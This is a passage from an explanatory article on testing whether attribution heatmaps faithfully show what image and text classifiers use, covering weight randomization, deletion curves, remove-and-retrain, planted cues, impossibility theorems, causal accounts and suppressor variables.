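Complexity is low when a few pixels have most of the importance and high when the importance is scattered. If it rises from 4 to 6 when the network is randomized, the score is (6 − 4) ÷ 4 = 0.5. Pure noise is equally complex before and after, so it scores about 0 and loses the advantage it had under SSIM. Randomizing the whole network at once also avoids half-random networks, in which learned features survive. A high score shows only that the trained network's heatmap is less complex than the randomized network's, not that it marks the right pixels.

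Another change is to start randomizing at the bottom of the network, which Binder and colleagues suggest because it destroys the learned features that survive when randomization starts at the top. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tried three orders of randomization on a new heatmap method. When the randomization accumulated from the top or from the bottom, the correlation with the original heatmap never exceeded 0.30. When the researchers randomized one layer at a time, three of the four correlations were close to 0.1, but the fourth was 0.92. Anyone who had randomized only that layer would have concluded that the heatmap did not depend on what the network had learned.

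Another check keeps the weights and changes the label. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, compares the heatmap for the label the network chose with one for a randomly chosen alternative. Rudin's pictures for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" are an informal version of this check. This check has the advantage of testing the network people will use, but the heatmaps for two labels could differ and both be wrong.

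### Results on newer networks

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, ran a weight test on convolutional networks and on vision transformers (ViTs). They randomized ten layers chosen at random, rather than working down from the top, and used photographs of cats and dogs. Their measure is:

change = 1 − absolute value of the correlation between the two heatmaps

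A result of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the heatmaps no longer correlate at all. These are some of the averages:

| Network | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.788 | 0.688 | 0.619 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.890 | 0.803 | 0.575 |
| ResNet-50, trained from scratch | 0.848 | 0.713 | 0.593 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.904 |
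| ViT-B/16, pretrained | 0.832 | 0.800 | 0.693 |
| ViT-L/16, pretrained | 0.785 | 0.801 | 0.571 |

In every network, all three methods depend on the weights, so the main 2018 result for gradients and Grad-CAM extends to transformers. Grad-CAM's heatmaps changed least, but that does not justify ranking it last, because they are smooth while gradients are noisy, and noise lowers correlations. Cedro and Chlebus did not test guided backpropagation.

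The largest difference is between the two versions of ResNet-50, where heatmaps for the pretrained one depended much more on the weights. But across three image collections and two types of network, pretraining significantly improved the match between heatmaps and marked regions in only 15 of 60 comparisons.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) randomized the weights of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 from the top down, and some heatmaps again kept part of their structure. On ViT-B/16, the unsigned rank correlation between the original heatmap and the one for random weights was 0.454 for a form of LRP, the highest of all the methods tested. On VGG-16, the correlation was 0.341 for another form of LRP.

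The paper also measured how much the calculation behind a heatmap changed. It treated the backward pass as a set of routes from the output to the pixels, each with a probability, and computed the distance between the routes in the trained and randomized networks. This distance jumped when the first layer became random and stayed near the level for a fully random network. Across images, the distance was almost unrelated to how similar the heatmaps were, with a correlation of at most 0.19.

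The method uses the learned weights, but much of the difference in routes disappears when it reduces the routes to one number per pixel. The paper acknowledges that the heatmap still fails. Someone who sees only the heatmap can't benefit from a difference in routes that it doesn't show.

### What a pass and a fail license

A pass shows that a heatmap depends in some way on the network's weights, or on the labels used in training, but it is not evidence that the heatmap is faithful. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) calls this dependence necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. For example, a program could use the weights to seed a random-number generator and print the resulting noise as a heatmap. It would pass both tests, because any change to the weights would give a completely different picture, even though the pixel values would have nothing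 to do with the network's output.

A heatmap can also be too sensitive to a network's weights. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes a complementary test by Kindermans and colleagues, which changes a network without changing its behaviour. Suppose a network computes 2x + 1. Adding 1 to every input and changing the network to 2x − 1 leaves its outputs the same. An original input of 1 becomes 2, and the output is still 3. The gradient also stays at 2, but gradient times input rises from 2 to 4. That rise reflects how the network represents its input, not a change in what mattered to the output.

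If a method fails the test, it needs more checking before anyone discards it. The researcher should repeat the test on a task where the trained and untrained networks ought to have different heatmaps, such as Yona and Greenfeld's pairs of photographs. The researcher should also check whether the comparison kept the minus signs and whether the randomization changed the class scores. If the heatmap still stays the same, it may contain some information about the network's design, but it can't show what the network learned.

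Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to an X-ray from a competition on estimating children's ages from bone X-rays. The heatmaps for a trained network and for one with random weights were almost impossible to tell apart. Guided backpropagation may respond to training on other tasks, but a radiologist could not use these heatmaps to check whether the network had learned anything about bones.

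## Does altering the highlighted parts alter the output?

A randomization test changes the network and checks whether the heatmap changes too. A perturbation test instead removes or alters the highlighted parts of the input and checks whether the output changes more than it does when other parts are removed or altered. This tests more directly whether a heatmap shows what affected the output.

The simplest version is occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus described in 2014. A program moves a grey patch across the photograph and records how far the class score falls at each position. These falls form a separate heatmap, in which each value is the effect of covering that place with that patch. Cedro and Chlebus used a variant that fills each patch with content from the same position in other images, so that it contains ordinary image content instead of grey.

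### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve tracks the label's probability as a program removes the highest-rated pixels first, as in the test of the hand-sign network. A smaller area under the curve means a better ranking. Suppose two heatmaps of the same bird photograph give these invented results:

| Pixels removed | Probability of "bird", heatmap A | Probability of "bird", heatmap B |
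|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The area under each curve is the sum of four steps, where each step is the average of the probabilities at its two ends multiplied by its width of 0.25. The area is 0.29 for heatmap A and 0.54 for heatmap B, so A did better at finding the pixels that the output depends on. The two curves always have the same endpoints, because both start with the whole photograph and end with none of it.

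For an insertion curve, the program adds pixels instead of removing them. It starts from a blank or heavily blurred image and adds the highest-rated pixels first. A good heatmap makes the probability rise early, so the area under the curve is large.

The two curves can rate the same heatmap differently. Suppose again that either the head or the wing alone is enough for "bird". The probability jumps on the insertion curve as soon as either part appears, but stays high on the deletion curve until both are gone. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that a deletion test treats whichever part is removed first as useless, although the network may have used both.

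Researchers who study text use a similar pair of scores, which DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2020) defined in *ERASER*:

comprehensiveness = probability for the full text − probability without the highlighted words

sufficiency = probability for the full text − probability for the highlighted words alone

Suppose a network gives the review "A slow start, but a wonderful film" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and the explanation highlights "wonderful". If the probability falls to 0.55 without that word, comprehensiveness is 0.40, and if it falls to 0.90 with that word alone, sufficiency is 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite its name, low sufficiency, because the highlighted words alone should give nearly the same probability as the full text. Highlighting every word would give a perfect sufficiency of zero, so the scores are only useful for comparing explanations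 of similar length.

### Unfamiliar inputs

The main objection to these tests is that they use inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph full of holes or a review cut down to one word. The output score may fall because the input is strange, even if the missing part was unimportant.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much a network's accuracy can fall because altered photographs are unlike those it was trained on. Their network, a ResNet-50, classified 76.68 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. They then trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, and these networks reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels still held most of the information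 needed to classify the photographs, so most of the original network's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar input.

The original network really does fail on such images, but someone reading a heatmap usually wants to know what mattered in the intact photograph. Comparing removal by the heatmap's ranking with random removal helps a little, since both make holes. It does not solve the problem, because one large hole and thousands of scattered dots may be unfamiliar to the network in different ways.

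### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues address this problem with a method called remove-and-retrain (ROAR). They compute a heatmap for every training and test photograph, replace the highest-rated pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered photographs. Because the new network was trained on photographs with missing pixels, low accuracy probably means that the removed pixels held information it needed.

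The method was first tried on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which helped to predict the label. Features were removed according to the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone.

The main experiment covered three collections of photographs and 18 ways of computing a heatmap. The researchers made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each version. These are the accuracies, in per cent, after they removed the top 90 per cent of pixels from photographs of birds (Birdsnap) and of food (Food 101):

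| How pixels were ranked | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| At random | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Edge detector | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Plain gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02 | 83.14 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 8.34 |

A lower figure is better here. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal, and SmoothGrad did worse still. There were some exceptions when fewer pixels were removed. For example, guided backpropagation slightly outperformed random removal on Birdsnap when 10 per cent of pixels were removed.

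SmoothGrad-Squared did far better than chance, although it differs from SmoothGrad only in squaring the gradients before averaging them, so that positive and negative ones no longer cancel out. VarGrad, which uses the variance of the gradients across the noisy copies, did about as well.

The other methods did worse than chance partly because the researchers ranked pixels by signed value. A pixel with a strongly negative value therefore stayed in the photograph almost to the end, even if the network depended on it heavily. When Hooker and colleagues squared the values first, the three basic methods did slightly better than random removal. They also noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered across the image. A new network can often work out a missing pixel from its neighbours, but it cannot work out a whole missing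 object that way.

### A different network, and a taste for blur

The accuracy scores come from retrained networks, not from the network that produced the heatmaps. Zhou and colleagues show why this matters with a simple case. Suppose the original network uses only feature 1, but feature 2 predicts the label equally well. A correct heatmap marks feature 1. When the researcher removes feature 1 and retrains, the new network learns to use feature 2 and is just as accurate, so the correct heatmap fails the test.

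Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If duplicated information keeps accuracy from falling, accuracy should drop sharply once the last copy is removed, which is why they test several levels of removal. That drop would show that the information was duplicated, but not which copy the original network used. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly concludes that the retrained networks mainly indicate how well a method finds the dataset's key features.

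The new network can also learn from the shape of the holes. If a method cuts a cat-shaped hole in every cat photograph, the network can learn to recognise the hole, so its accuracy stays high and a good heatmap gets a bad score. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a variant called remove-and-debias (ROAD), which makes holes harder to see by filling them with a noisy blend of the surrounding colours.

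Remove-and-retrain also gives higher scores to blurry heatmaps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a retraining test on small photographs. Removing the pixels ranked highest by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation did not lower accuracy until 70 per cent of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM did much better. The researchers suspected that its smoothness helped, so they smoothed their own method's heatmaps, and the method's score rose to about the same level as Grad-CAM's.

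Song, Cha and Seo (2023) tested this more widely in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They blurred heatmaps without using the network, the photographs or the labels, so the blurring could not add information about the network. Blurring still improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 with ROAD. Some improvements were small, and the results for Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps are already smooth, were inconclusive.

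Blurring helps because it joins scattered pixels into solid patches. Song and colleagues showed this effect by removing random parts of bird photographs, without using a heatmap. Retrained networks were right 71 per cent of the time when half of each photograph was removed as scattered pixels, but 28 per cent of the time when half was removed as a single rectangle. This may also explain some of SmoothGrad-Squared's success, since that method tended to remove whole objects.

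They also proved that a heatmap with no information about the network can score better than one that identifies exactly what the network uses. Suppose the label depends only on the first of two pixels. Some networks rely on the first, and others mistakenly rely on the second. For the mistaken networks, a faithful heatmap marks the second pixel, and removing that pixel leaves the label easy to predict. A program that always marks the first pixel, without examining the network, gets a better score.

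### Networks trained to handle missing inputs

Another approach is to make missing inputs familiar from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build this into their definition of faithfulness, which has two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the explanation to predict what happens when someone intervenes on the input or on the network's internal variables:

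|observed change in the score − change predicted from the explanation| ≤ a chosen tolerance

If the explanation predicts that hiding a word will lower the score by 2.0 and the score actually falls by 1.9, the prediction and the result agree within a tolerance of 0.2. The second condition, validity, requires that the network was trained to handle that kind of intervention. By this definition, gradients usually fail on agreement, because the effect of a tiny change may not predict the effect of removing a word. Occlusion usually fails on validity, because the network was not trained on inputs containing the grey patch or blank that replaces the missing part.

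Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs propose a rival kind of model that should meet both conditions. During training, the model learns to fill in words hidden behind a mask symbol, so a masked word is an ordinary input. People use the same model that learned to handle masks, so the objection about a different network does not apply. Their model, Steerling-8B, scores within about 10 per cent of the average for models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training.

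Training with masks makes the test fairer but does not solve the problem of duplicated evidence. If either "wonderful" or "superb" is enough for a positive rating, hiding one changes little, so each gets a score near zero. Adding the scores then wrongly predicts that hiding both would barely change the rating. The explanation is faithful for single words but not for pairs. Madsen and colleagues allow for this by defining faithfulness relative to a stated set of interventions.

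The definition is also of little use for an existing image classifier that wasn't trained on masked images. Eval-X, a variant of remove-and-retrain, trains a second classifier on photographs with random pixels missing, but that again tests a different network.

### Planted cues

Researchers can check a heatmap if they already know what the network uses. Zhou and colleagues created such a case with photographs of easily confused bird species. They first replaced each photograph's label with one of two labels chosen at random, so the bird no longer helped to predict the label. They then added a cue, such as a watermark, a blur or a change in brightness, to every photograph with one of the two labels. A network that gets nearly all the labels right must be using the cue.

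The random labels are essential. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) had earlier used photographs of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the label, and they assumed that a correct heatmap would mark the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same photographs and found that it could also classify the animals without the background, so a heatmap that marked the animal might have been correct.

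They trained 100 networks, of which 70 per cent were right on more than 95 per cent of new photographs. For each of these they calculated:

attribution share = sum of absolute heatmap values in the cue's area ÷ sum over the whole image

The share should be close to 1. For a random heatmap, it would equal the fraction of the image that the cue covers, so 0.4 for a cue covering 40 per cent. The tests included the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, along with LIME and SHAP, which alter parts of the image. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's responses to the altered copies, and SHAP estimates Shapley values.

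None of the five methods consistently achieved a share close to 1. SHAP did best, averaging 0.69 where the cue covered 40 per cent of the image, but its success varied greatly with the type of cue. The standard is strict, since a heatmap with 69 per cent of its total in the right area might still help someone notice a watermark. It would be less useful for a cue such as a slight blur, which is hard to see even when the heatmap highlights the right place.

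The share should also have risen during training, as the networks came to rely on the cue. It rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks, and the rise was slight or erratic for other combinations of method and cue. Heatmaps also tended to detect the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although a network can use a missing watermark as evidence for the other label.

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) found a similar asymmetry in GPT-2, a small language model. They scored the model's internal features instead of its input. When they added a clause expressing an opinion to a neutral sentence, the attribution methods ranked an affected feature above an unaffected one about 79 per cent of the time. When they deleted the one opinion word from a sentence, the figure was 52 per cent, barely better than chance.

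The feature rankings from three of their methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, also correlated much more strongly with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects of altering the features (at most 0.28). Several methods can evidently give the same wrong answer, so agreement between heatmaps is weak evidence that they are right.

Zhou and colleagues' method can also test explanations that select words. A rationale model has one part that picks words from a text and another that classifies the text using only those words. The researchers gave beer reviews random labels and made the articles ("a" or "the") in one half of each review match the label, while the articles in the other half were irrelevant. One type of rationale model often selected irrelevant articles and missed some of the useful ones, yet it was still more than 97 per cent accurate. The selected words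 were enough to classify the reviews accurately, but a reader could not tell which of them mattered.

In all these experiments, the researchers knew what to look for. Someone who already suspects a watermark can compare the network's output with and without it and doesn't need a heatmap. Heatmaps would be most valuable for finding cues that nobody suspects. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this use in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They also trained networks to rely on planted cues, but assessed the explanations from the position of a user who did not know the cue. The methods were ineffective for such a user, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heatmaps could also make a network appear to rely on a cue when it did not.

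Planted cues are simpler than most of what a network learns. Chaszczewicz warns that results from data with known answers may not carry over to real data, and *AttributionLab* (2023), which uses entirely artificial data and networks, acknowledges that such settings may look primitive. Still, a method that misses a cue the network certainly uses is hard to trust where nobody knows the answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend that developers plant a known cue and check that their chosen method finds it before they apply the method to the real network.

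### Do larger networks give better heatmaps?

When researchers cannot plant a cue, they often compare heatmaps with regions that people have marked, such as the outline of a cat or an infected area of a lung. Cedro and Chlebus used such regions to test whether larger networks have better heatmaps. They compared 11 networks, with 6.9 million to 302.8 million adjustable weights, on one collection of pet photographs and two of chest X-rays. They measured how well the highest-rated pixels matched the marked region, and in a second measure they also checked whether negative values fell outside it.

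In most comparisons, smaller networks matched or beat larger ones. Some networks classified images well even though their heatmaps barely overlapped the marked regions. The heatmaps could have been wrong, or the networks could have been using something outside those regions, such as a mark left by the scanner. A test of location cannot distinguish between these explanations. The results are therefore evidence that larger networks' heatmaps match human annotations no better than smaller networks' do, but only indirect evidence about faithfulness.

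### What some heatmaps cannot reveal

The failures so far concern particular networks and datasets. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit for methods that are complete and linear, which include integrated gradients and SHAP. A complete method's values add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline (SHAP uses the average output over many baselines). Linear here means that if the output is a sum of one function per feature, each feature gets the value it would get from its own function alone.

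Three functions of one input show the problem. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 2:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Effect of a small increase at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ÷ 2 | 0 | 1 | Output rises |
| The smaller of x and 1 | 0 | 1 | No change |
| The smaller of 2x and 3 − x | 0 | 1 | Output falls |

With only one input, a complete method has to give it the whole difference between the two outputs, which is 1 in every row. That value doesn't show whether a small increase in the input would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Completeness is still useful for dividing credit. The second function is the earlier example of saturation, where integrated gradients rightly gave credit to an input whose gradient was zero.

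The theorem extends this to networks with many features. Suppose a user wants to decide between two accounts of how the output responds as one feature changes within a certain range, for example that it rises or that it falls. If the user has only the heatmap values, then:

chance of recognising the first behaviour + chance of recognising the second ≤ 1

Each chance of a correct answer is for the network on which the user does worst. No way of reading the heatmap improves on guessing, because the two chances never add up to more than 1. A coin toss already gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and always answering "rises" gives 1 + 0 = 1.

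The theorem also requires the baseline to include values outside the range that the question is about. A black baseline meets this condition for small changes to a mid-grey pixel, but not to one that is already black. The networks considered must also be flexible enough to combine either behaviour within the range with different behaviour outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks can do this if they are reasonably large, but purely linear models cannot, and these methods give the right answer for linear models.

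The result concerns what users can infer from one class of attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey describe it more broadly, as showing that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements. The result does not cover the plain gradient, which is not complete. It is also a worst-case result, so trained networks might behave well enough for the heatmaps to be useful in practice.

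Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets, such as credit applications, and three datasets of small images. They altered one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range, and asked whether raising it would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. Using integrated gradients or SHAP to answer these questions was close to guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. In the image tests, a feature was a single pixel, but people usually read a heatmap by region, so these results are weaker evidence about large highlighted areas.

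The theorem matters for decisions people already make with these methods. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on estimated survival. A value near zero does not justify that conclusion, because positive and negative effects can cancel out between the baseline and the case in question.

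The gradient still correctly shows whether a sufficiently small change to a feature affects the output. For larger changes, the user can run the network repeatedly on altered inputs. If at least a tenth of the possible alterations to a feature would noticeably change the output, 22 random tries have a 90 per cent chance of finding one. This works for any network whose output cannot change too abruptly, but the number of runs grows very quickly with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a user would need about 20,000 runs to find out whether a network responds to a watermark of just ten pixels, and the user would first have to suspect the watermark.

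## Is what a heatmap highlights a cause of the output, or a reason for it?

Running a network again on an altered photograph is an experiment, and the interventionist account of causation explains what we can learn from it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the mathematics of this account, and the philosopher James Woodward turned it into a theory of causal explanation. On this account, X is a cause of Y if intervening on X would change Y in at least some circumstances. Intervening on X means setting it to a chosen value, overriding whatever normally determines it, and letting the rest of the system respond. Any effect the intervention has on Y must go through X.

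A barometer usually falls before a storm, so its reading predicts storms well. But pushing the needle down by hand does not bring on a storm, so the reading does not cause the weather.

Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, write a causal model as a set of equations that determine the values of its variables. An intervention on X replaces the equation for X with a fixed value. The equations run in one direction. If X = U + Y, changing Y changes X, but setting X to a new value does not change Y.

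### Setting pixels and changing the world

An image classifier fits this scheme unusually well. In the causal model that Chockler and Halpern discuss, the pixels are variables, no pixel affects another, and the network's formula determines the output. Unlike medical researchers who study smoking, a researcher studying a classifier can set any pixel to any value, hold the others fixed, and rerun the network as often as necessary.

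Under the general definition, nearly every pixel is a cause, because changing it would slightly change the output for some setting of the other pixels. A heatmap is useful only if it shows something more specific, such as which pixels made a difference in this photograph and how much.

Causes of the output also differ from causes of the thing in the picture. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses one variable for the true feature of an object and another for the number that goes into the algorithm. The two are normally equal, but intervening on the input makes them differ. Suppose a tumour produces a pale patch on a scan, and the patch causes the network to output "tumour". Painting out the patch changes the output but has no effect on the tumour.

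Sarpong and Commey classify most heatmap scores as associations, which become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. This is right if "feature" means something in the world, like a patient's tumour. It is too strict for the numbers fed into the network, because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny intervention on one of those numbers.

### When either input would be enough

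Interventions give a puzzling result when two inputs would each have been enough, as with the bird's head and wing. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Suppose a network outputs the larger of two numbers:

f = max(a, b)

Both inputs are 1, and each has a baseline of 0. Replacing either input alone with 0 leaves the output at 1, but replacing both lowers it to 0.

When a and b are both 1, the gradient of their maximum has no single value. Raising a by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01, but lowering a by 0.01 changes nothing, because b is still 1. Software still has to return a number, and that number depends on how the network computes the maximum. If it uses a + ReLU(b − a), a gets a gradient of 1 and b gets 0, because an inactive ReLU passes no gradient back. If it uses b + ReLU(a − b), the gradients swap, although the output is the same for every input.

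The Shapley value divides the credit between the inputs. It starts from the baseline and adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order:

Shapley value of an input = average over all orders of (output just after adding it − output just before)

If a is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and b then adds nothing. If b is added first, the credit is reversed. Averaging over the two orders gives each input ½, and these shares add up to the difference the inputs made together. Shapley values are also steadier than the gradient. With a = 1 and b = 0.99, they are 0.505 and 0.495, while the gradient is 1 for a and 0 for b. But a Shapley value is a share of credit averaged over experiments with different results, so a value of ½ does not mean that removing a would halve the output.

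Halpern and Pearl approached the problem through actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular result on a particular occasion. In the version that Chockler and Halpern use, a set of facts is an actual cause of a result if:

- the facts and the result both occurred;
- changing all of those facts would have prevented the result, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values;
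- no smaller part of the set meets the second condition.

In the example, suppose a and b can only be 0 or 1. Setting a to 0 leaves the output at 1, so a = 1 is not an actual cause by itself, and neither is b = 1. Setting both to 0 changes the output, so the pair is the actual cause. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) adopts Halpern's convention that part of a cause is also a cause, which makes a and b both causes even though setting either one alone to 0 doesn't change the output.

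Holding other variables fixed matters when one cause pre-empts another. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Her throw counts as a cause even though Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without it. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. Input pixels do not pre-empt one another in the simple model, but units inside a network can.

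Chockler and Halpern distinguish an explanation from a cause. They define an explanation, roughly, as a minimal set of facts that guarantees the result across all the situations under consideration and includes part of an actual cause. They imagine an election in which one vote is enough to win. If A and C vote for the candidate and B abstains, the two votes together are the cause of the win, but each vote is an explanation by itself. A classifier that outputs 1 if any of three pixels is on has the same structure. Under a rival definition by Mothilal and colleagues, the only explanation would be all three votes together, which Chockler and Halpern find unreasonable.

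A photograph often has several explanations, each enough to produce the label. For one picture of a cat, they might be the ears and nose, the tail and hind paws, or the front paws and fur. Most tools output only one, so the tail and hind paws could be unmarked and still have been enough for "cat". Sufficient pixels can also produce the label with very low confidence, only 0.04 in one example from *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*. A complete explanation, in the strictest sense tried there, took 82 per cent of the image.

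Actual causation also has a numerical form, the degree of responsibility, which *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) compares with its own measure for images. If the inputs do not affect one another, an input's responsibility is 1 divided by the number of facts in the smallest actual cause that includes it. For the maximum, each input's responsibility is ½, the same as its Shapley value.

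Responsibility and the Shapley value can also differ. Suppose the output is 1 if either a is 1 or b and c are both 1, and that all three inputs are 1. The smallest causes are the pairs {a, b} and {a, c}, so each input has a responsibility of ½. The Shapley values are ⅔ for a and ⅙ each for b and c, because a is decisive in four of the six orders in which the inputs can be added, and b and c in one each. The measures differ because responsibility depends on how many other inputs would have to change before an input became decisive, while the Shapley value depends on how often it is decisive across those orders.

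Labels that report an absence are harder for all of these approaches. A tumour could be anywhere in the brain, so every part of a scan matters to the label "no tumour". Chockler and Halpern point out that existing tools start by ranking the pixels, and there is no obvious ranking for "no tumour". They argue that an explanation should include pixels from all the most likely tumour sites, with values that make a tumour there unlikely. They would also judge the explanation against scans of patients whose doctors suspected a tumour, because tumours are so rare in the general population that almost any pixel would seem to guarantee "no tumour".

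### An input that only removes noise

An input can affect the output without being evidence for it. Let z be the quantity that a network should predict, either −1 or 1, and let d be noise that has nothing to do with z. The network receives two inputs:

x₁ = z + d

x₂ = d

It can recover z exactly by subtraction:

f = x₁ − x₂ = z

If z = 1 and d = 3, then x₁ is 4, x₂ is 3, and the output is 1. Setting x₂ to 0 while leaving x₁ at 4 raises the output to 4, so x₂ is a cause of the output. But someone who knew only that x₂ was 3 would know nothing about z. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, because it improves a prediction by removing noise from another input.

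The gradient is 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, so a heatmap of absolute values would colour them equally, as *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes of the same example. A suppressor can even get the higher score. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a version in which the noise in the two inputs is related but not identical. For the best possible linear classifier, ignoring signs:

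weight of x₂ ÷ weight of x₁ = c × s₁ ÷ s₂

Here c is the correlation between the two noises, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. If c is 0.8 and s₁ is three times s₂, the ratio is 2.4. So x₂, which carries no information about z by itself, looks more than twice as important as x₁, which does.

Suppressors also occur in medicine. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021) describe a disease that is equally common in both sexes and has a physiological marker whose normal level differs between men and women. A model can diagnose the disease more accurately by subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that sex is linked to the disease.

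Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that a method should mark a feature as important only if that feature, taken alone, has a statistical association with the target. Gradients, integrated gradients, LRP, LIME and SHAP all fail this requirement because they mark suppressors as important. Haufe and colleagues conclude that these methods cannot reliably show whether a model agrees with expert knowledge, which new associations the data contain, or what to change in the world to get a better result. Perturbation tests do not detect this problem, because removing x₂ makes the predictions worse and so a heatmap that marks x₂ seems faithful.

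They write of a very similar example that intervening on the suppressor would not affect the model's output. This is true if the noise changes in the world, because both inputs then change and the effects cancel, but not if a researcher changes only the number fed in as x₂.

Some methods do give suppressors a score of zero. One, called Pattern, uses the covariance between each input and the model's output, which measures how much the two rise and fall together across the data. In the example, the covariance is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ (if z is −1 and 1 equally often). Such methods need the training data as well as the model.

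But requiring each feature to be informative on its own is too strict for some tasks. *cc-Shapley* (2026) objects that variables can jointly carry information that none of them carries alone. Suppose a label is 1 when exactly one of two coin tosses comes up heads. Neither toss alone is associated with the label, but together they determine it, so the requirement would rule out highlighting either one. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not cover such interactions.

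Even a suppressor carries information when combined with other features. *cc-Shapley* traces suppression to collider bias, in which two unrelated causes become associated once we know their common effect. Here z and d both affect x₁. If we know that x₁ is 4, learning that d is 3 tells us that z is 1.

### Explaining the model or the data

Defenders of heatmaps can reply that heatmaps are meant to explain the model, not the data. The model uses x₂, so a heatmap that left x₂ unmarked would misrepresent the model.

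Janzing and colleagues give an example that supports this reply. A model computes f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and ignores x₂. In the data, both inputs are 0 half the time and both are 1 the other half. To find Shapley values when both are 1, a program must estimate the output from only one input. It could use the data to infer the other. Knowing that x₂ is 1 then raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, because x₁ must also be 1. If x₁ is already known, x₂ adds nothing. So x₂ gets a Shapley value of (0.5 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.25, although it never affects the output.

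Janzing and colleagues prefer to treat adding x₂ as an intervention. Setting x₂ to 1 does not change how often x₁ is 1, so the expected output stays at 0.5 and x₂ gets a score of zero. This approach requires no knowledge of how the features affect one another in the world. The method in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) does require that knowledge, because it aims to also count the effects a feature has on the prediction through other features.

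Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on the user's purpose. In one test, they trained a model on loan records to predict which borrowers would default. They then replaced each applicant's features with averages, starting with the features that had the highest Shapley values. The predicted risk fell much further when they ordered the features by interventional Shapley values than when they used values that accounted for correlations in the data. An applicant who wants a different prediction from the bank's model therefore needs an explanation that is true to the model.

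The other test used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The values that reflected correlations identified more of the 40 genes. A biologist cares about the genes and uses the model only to find them. When several genes vary together, the model may have relied on one of them and not used the one that affects the response.

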